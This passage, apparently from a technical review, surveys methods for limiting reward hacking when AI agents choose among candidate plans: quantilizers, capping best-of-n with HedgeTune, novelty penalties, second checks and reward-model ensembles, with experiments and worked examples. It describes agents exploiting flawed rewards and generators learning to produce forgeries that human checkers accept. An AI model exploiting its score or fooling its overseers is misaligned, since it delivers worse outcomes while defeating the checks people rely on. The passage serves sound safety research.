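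The limit also applies to only one choice at a time. Suppose a trader buys a certain share on one day in ten, and buying always scores highest. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh each morning will buy every day. If the trader's days were independent, the trader would buy ten days in a row, which might be enough to corner the market, once in ten billion tries. The quantilizer is certain to do so. A 0.1-quantilizer that chose a whole ten-day plan at once would do so at most once in a billion tries.

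Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad rewards. A car had to reach a finishing line quickly, but it earned reward for being far to the right. A one-legged robot had to hop forward, but it earned reward for leaning forward. A pinball player got the ordinary game score, although Carey wanted it to avoid trapping the ball between two bumpers. People supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations of each task, and the quantilizers learned to imitate only the demonstrations that scored highest.

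In all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the bad reward exploited it, and the quantilizers outperformed them. On the hopping task, the quantilizer that copied the top 1 per cent also did substantially better than plain imitation, but on the car and pinball tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey points out that a real quantilizer has only a sample of demonstrations and copies them imperfectly, and the guarantee covers neither problem.

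Turner and Baker ask where the base distribution would come from and how anyone would set q. They doubt that any suitable q exists if all possible sequences of actions are equally likely under the base distribution. Suppose one random sequence in a trillion makes a lot of diamonds, while one in a billion makes none but scores higher because of an error in the value function. The wrongly scored sequences then outnumber the good ones by a thousand to one and rank above them, so no choice of q gives the agent much chance of making diamonds.

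A base distribution of human behaviour avoids this, since people seldom exploit errors in a value function they have never seen, but it limits what a quantilizer can achieve. The quantilizer can't do anything people never do, and it needs a q of about one in a million to achieve something people achieve once in a million tries. With a q that small, the theorem allows a million times the usual harm.

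### Limiting the number of candidates

An agent can also keep the ordinary best-of-n rule and use the n that works best. Two papers describe how to find this n from a sample of answers with known true values.

Both start by replacing each score with its rank. Write u for the share of the generator's answers that an answer outscores, and Q(u) for the average true value of answers at that rank. The winner among n candidates has rank u with density n × u^(n−1), so the average true value of the agent's choice is

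V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

with u running from 0 to 1. The curve Q therefore contains everything needed to predict the result for any n. As n grows, the formula gives nearly all the weight to the highest ranks. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1 per cent almost half the time.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, turned this into a tuning method called HedgeTune. Developers collect a set of answers, record each one's score and true value, and convert the scores to ranks. The program then finds the n at which V stops rising, by solving

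∫ Q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

and rounds it to a whole number. The calibration happens once, and afterwards the agent needs only its ordinary scores.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer choice rule, in which the agent draws one of its n candidates at random with probability proportional to exp(λS), where λ controls how strongly the agent favours high scores. In a simulated case, the score was correct except among the top 5 per cent of answers, where higher scores meant lower true values. With about 50 or more candidates, tuning λ made the agent's average true value about 10 per cent higher than with plain best-of-n. The researchers also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true values. Tuning found the peak when true value rose and then fell, and the best setting ignored the score when it was always misleading.

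HedgeTune relies on V having at most one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state this as a theorem for any bounded true value, but that claim is too strong. Suppose the lowest-ranked 90 per cent of answers are worth 0.5 and the rest are worth 0, except that answers ranked between the top 1 in 1,000 and the top 1 in 100,000 are worth 1. The average result, V, is 0.45 with one candidate, 0.08 with twenty, 0.94 with 5,000 and almost 0 with a million, so it has at least two turning points.

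Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the missing condition in *Whether or Where?*, where they prove that V can't have more turning points than Q. So if true value rises with rank up to some point and then falls, the agent's average result also has a single peak. This is because an extra candidate changes the outcome only if it outranks the best one so far, and the agent then gains or loses the difference in Q between the two ranks. Averaging these differences can smooth out a turn in Q but can't add one.

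If the average has a single peak, developers can estimate the gain from each further candidate and stop before the first that brings no gain. In the 1 per cent example with a loss of 10, the second candidate raises the average by 0.45, the third by 0.17, the fourth by 0.07 and the fifth by 0.02. The sixth lowers it by 0.01, so developers would stop at five, the best number found earlier. In the example with several turns, developers using this rule would stop at one candidate and miss the much better result at 5,000.

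Gui and colleagues tested a cap of this kind on public records covering 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt whose correctness was known. They split the prompts in half. On one half, they checked whether the four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer, and if so, they chose the n that worked best. They then measured the effect on the other half.

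In six of the 65 combinations, the top answers were worse than average, and all six involved writing programs. With one reward model, accuracy was highest with two candidates and 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. With three others, it was highest with a single candidate and between 8 and 17 points lower with 32. Capping the number of candidates raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations, but by less than one point across all 65, because most needed no cap. Ordinary pairwise accuracy was almost as good for identifying the combinations at risk, so it is more useful as a warning than the earlier worked examples suggest, although it can't be used to set the cap.

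The right cap on the number of candidates can change with the system. In a separate test with mathematics problems, one reward model gave the best results at 64 candidates when it was given both the question and the answer, but at four when it was given only the answer, in a different format.

A cap on the number of candidates also can't go beyond the data. Gui and colleagues proved that, with n candidates, a fault confined to the top fraction δ of ranks can change the average result by at most nδ times the full range of true values. If the fault affects one answer in 10,000, its effect at 32 candidates is at most about 0.3 per cent of that range, too small to notice. At 100,000 candidates, the fault could decide almost every choice. They therefore advise against extending a rising curve past the number of answers in the sample.

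Both methods need true values for a sample of answers from the same generator, including enough high-scoring ones. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a language model or a larger reward model too expensive for everyday use could supply them. That would work for estimation errors that the larger model doesn't make. But if its designers trained it on the same wrong standard, it will give high scores to the same bad plans, and the calibration will lead the agent to compare more plans.

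### Distrusting unfamiliar candidates

A value function is most likely to be wrong about candidates unlike those in its training data. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) built a selection rule that penalizes such candidates. The rule reverses an exploration technique that rewards an agent for finding things it can't yet predict.

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of internal numbers before it produces a score. The researchers trained a second, smaller network to predict some of these numbers, using ordinary answers from the language model as examples. The second network predicts well for answers like those it has seen and badly for strange ones. Write A for its squared prediction error. The agent then chooses the answer with the highest value of

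S − λA

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the second network takes only prompts and the language model's own answers, so nobody has to judge whether the answers are correct. Choosing λ well does require some true values. On a scale where 0 means the score alone and 1 means the penalty alone, settings of 0.6 to 0.8 worked best, and a setting of 0.2 brought little improvement.

In the main test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The second network had learned from answers to GSM8K's training questions. The true value was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers then used the same network, without retraining, on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and on reasoning problems mostly from outside mathematics (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first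 at the best number of candidates and then at 512.

| Problems | Score only | Score with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

At 512 candidates, the penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 points. It also raised peak accuracy, so it did more than undo the harm from too many candidates. With the penalty, the average accuracy in the paper's table still falls by 1.5 points after the peak, although the paper describes it as rising throughout.

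On the two harder sets, the agent did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar-looking answer. An agent in that position would do better to replace its value function than to penalize it. Some of the penalty's benefit may come from demoting badly formatted answers. In one example from the paper, the reward model gave a very high score to a long, wrong answer that didn't follow the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place out of 1,000.

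The method worked less well when the second network was larger, even though the larger networks had about half the prediction error of the small ones. With 512 candidates, the method's accuracy was 78 to 80 per cent with larger networks and 81 to 82 per cent with small ones. The researchers' explanation is that when a network predicts strange answers well, its prediction error no longer singles them out.

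They also criticize earlier cautious methods, in particular the choice rule of Huang and colleagues from the third section, which keeps the agent's choices close to the generator's ordinary output. They call it overly conservative because it discourages all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them, and so rejects some that are better. Their evidence is the rule's weak record against a well-tuned best-of-n, described earlier. Adam Block co-wrote both this paper and the one by Huang and colleagues, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival group.

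But the newer method can make the same mistake. Suppose an ordinary plan scores 2 with a penalty of 0.1, and a new medical treatment correctly scores 4 with a penalty of 3. The agent picks the ordinary plan even though the treatment is better. Shah had the same worry about agents that stick to familiar plans.

The penalty also doesn't protect against a bad plan that looks familiar. If a robot tipped out its dust bag many times in training, a plan to do it again will receive little or no penalty. The method is therefore better suited to estimation errors on unusual plans, which the experiments tested.

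### Getting a second opinion

An agent can check its plans using another value function, a test or a person's judgment. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the check makes the same mistakes as the original score.

In the 1 per cent example, suppose a second check rejects 90 per cent of the overrated plans and none of the accurately scored ones. One plan in 1,000 is then overrated and still passes, so the chance that a best-of-n agent acts on such a plan is 1 − 0.999^n. If the second check has the same flaw as the value function, every overrated plan passes and the chance of acting on one is no lower than without the check.

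| Candidates compared | No second check | Check catches 90% of overrated plans | Check shares the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63.2% | almost 100% |

With the good check, the agent can compare ten times as many candidates at about the same risk. If an overrated plan causes a loss of 10, the check raises the best number of candidates from five to about 35 and the best average result from 0.62 to 1.69. If the loss is 100, comparing plans without the check does harm, but with the check the agent does best with six candidates and averages 0.66.

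Real checks usually fall between these extremes. Suppose half the overrated plans exploit a flaw that the value function and the check share, and the check catches 90 per cent of the other half. It then catches 45 per cent of all overrated plans, and a best-of-100 agent still acts on an overrated plan 42 per cent of the time.

A person can review the highest-scoring plan and move to the next only if they reject that one. In this example, the overrated plans are all at the top of the list, so the person reviews them first. This gives the same protection as checking all hundred plans but takes only about two reviews on average.

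Developers often use several reward models instead and average their scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyzed how much this helps. If each of J models has error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

The first term shrinks as J grows, but the second approaches ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, four models cut the variance to 62.5 per cent of its original value, and adding more models can never cut it below 50 per cent, the level that two independent models would reach.

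Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of four real reward models and found that the panel was worth about 1.5 models with independent errors. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they had to use another reward model as the standard of truth, and any random error in that standard looks like an error that all four models share.

They also proved a limit on how much true value an agent gives up by choosing on the average score, compared with the best candidate in the batch. If errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected loss is at most

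2√(2v log n)

where v is the variance of the average error. A panel worth 1.5 independent models lowers this limit by 18 per cent, while going from ten candidates to a hundred raises it by 41 per cent. An agent that adds three reward models and then searches ten times as widely may end up with less protection than it started with.

Disagreement among the models, which many developers treat as a warning sign, can reveal errors that differ between models but not errors that all the models share. Averaging already reduces the errors that differ. Suppose five models each give a forged banknote a 9. They would give the same scores if the note were worth 9, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab proved this in general. To detect shared errors, developers need information about true value from outside the panel.

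Averaging helped only a little in their experiments. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and the researchers tested every combination of five reward models on 120 of the problems. With all five models, the chosen answer was correct for 10 per cent of the problems, about 3 points better than the average for a single model. A perfect judge would have found a correct answer for 37 per cent. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest or giving less weight to models with similar errors, were not clearly better than the plain average. Only 3 per cent of the language model's answers were correct, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

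Afrin and Shihab report that earlier studies of larger systems reached a similar conclusion. Ensembles often reduced the harm from selection, especially if their models already differed before the final training on people's preferences, but they did not remove mistakes that all the models shared.

Language models share errors on factual questions too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote missed an available right answer on about 14 per cent of questions. The models answered questions rather than scoring plans, so the figures are only indirect evidence about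 reward models.

A check that works differently from the value function is more likely to catch what the value function misses. For the counterfeiting agent, a second network trained on the counting machine's results would add nothing, but a bank clerk who examines the notes would catch most forgeries. The clerk would catch fewer if developers then trained the agent's generator on the clerk's approval, because the generator could learn to produce forgeries that clerks accept.
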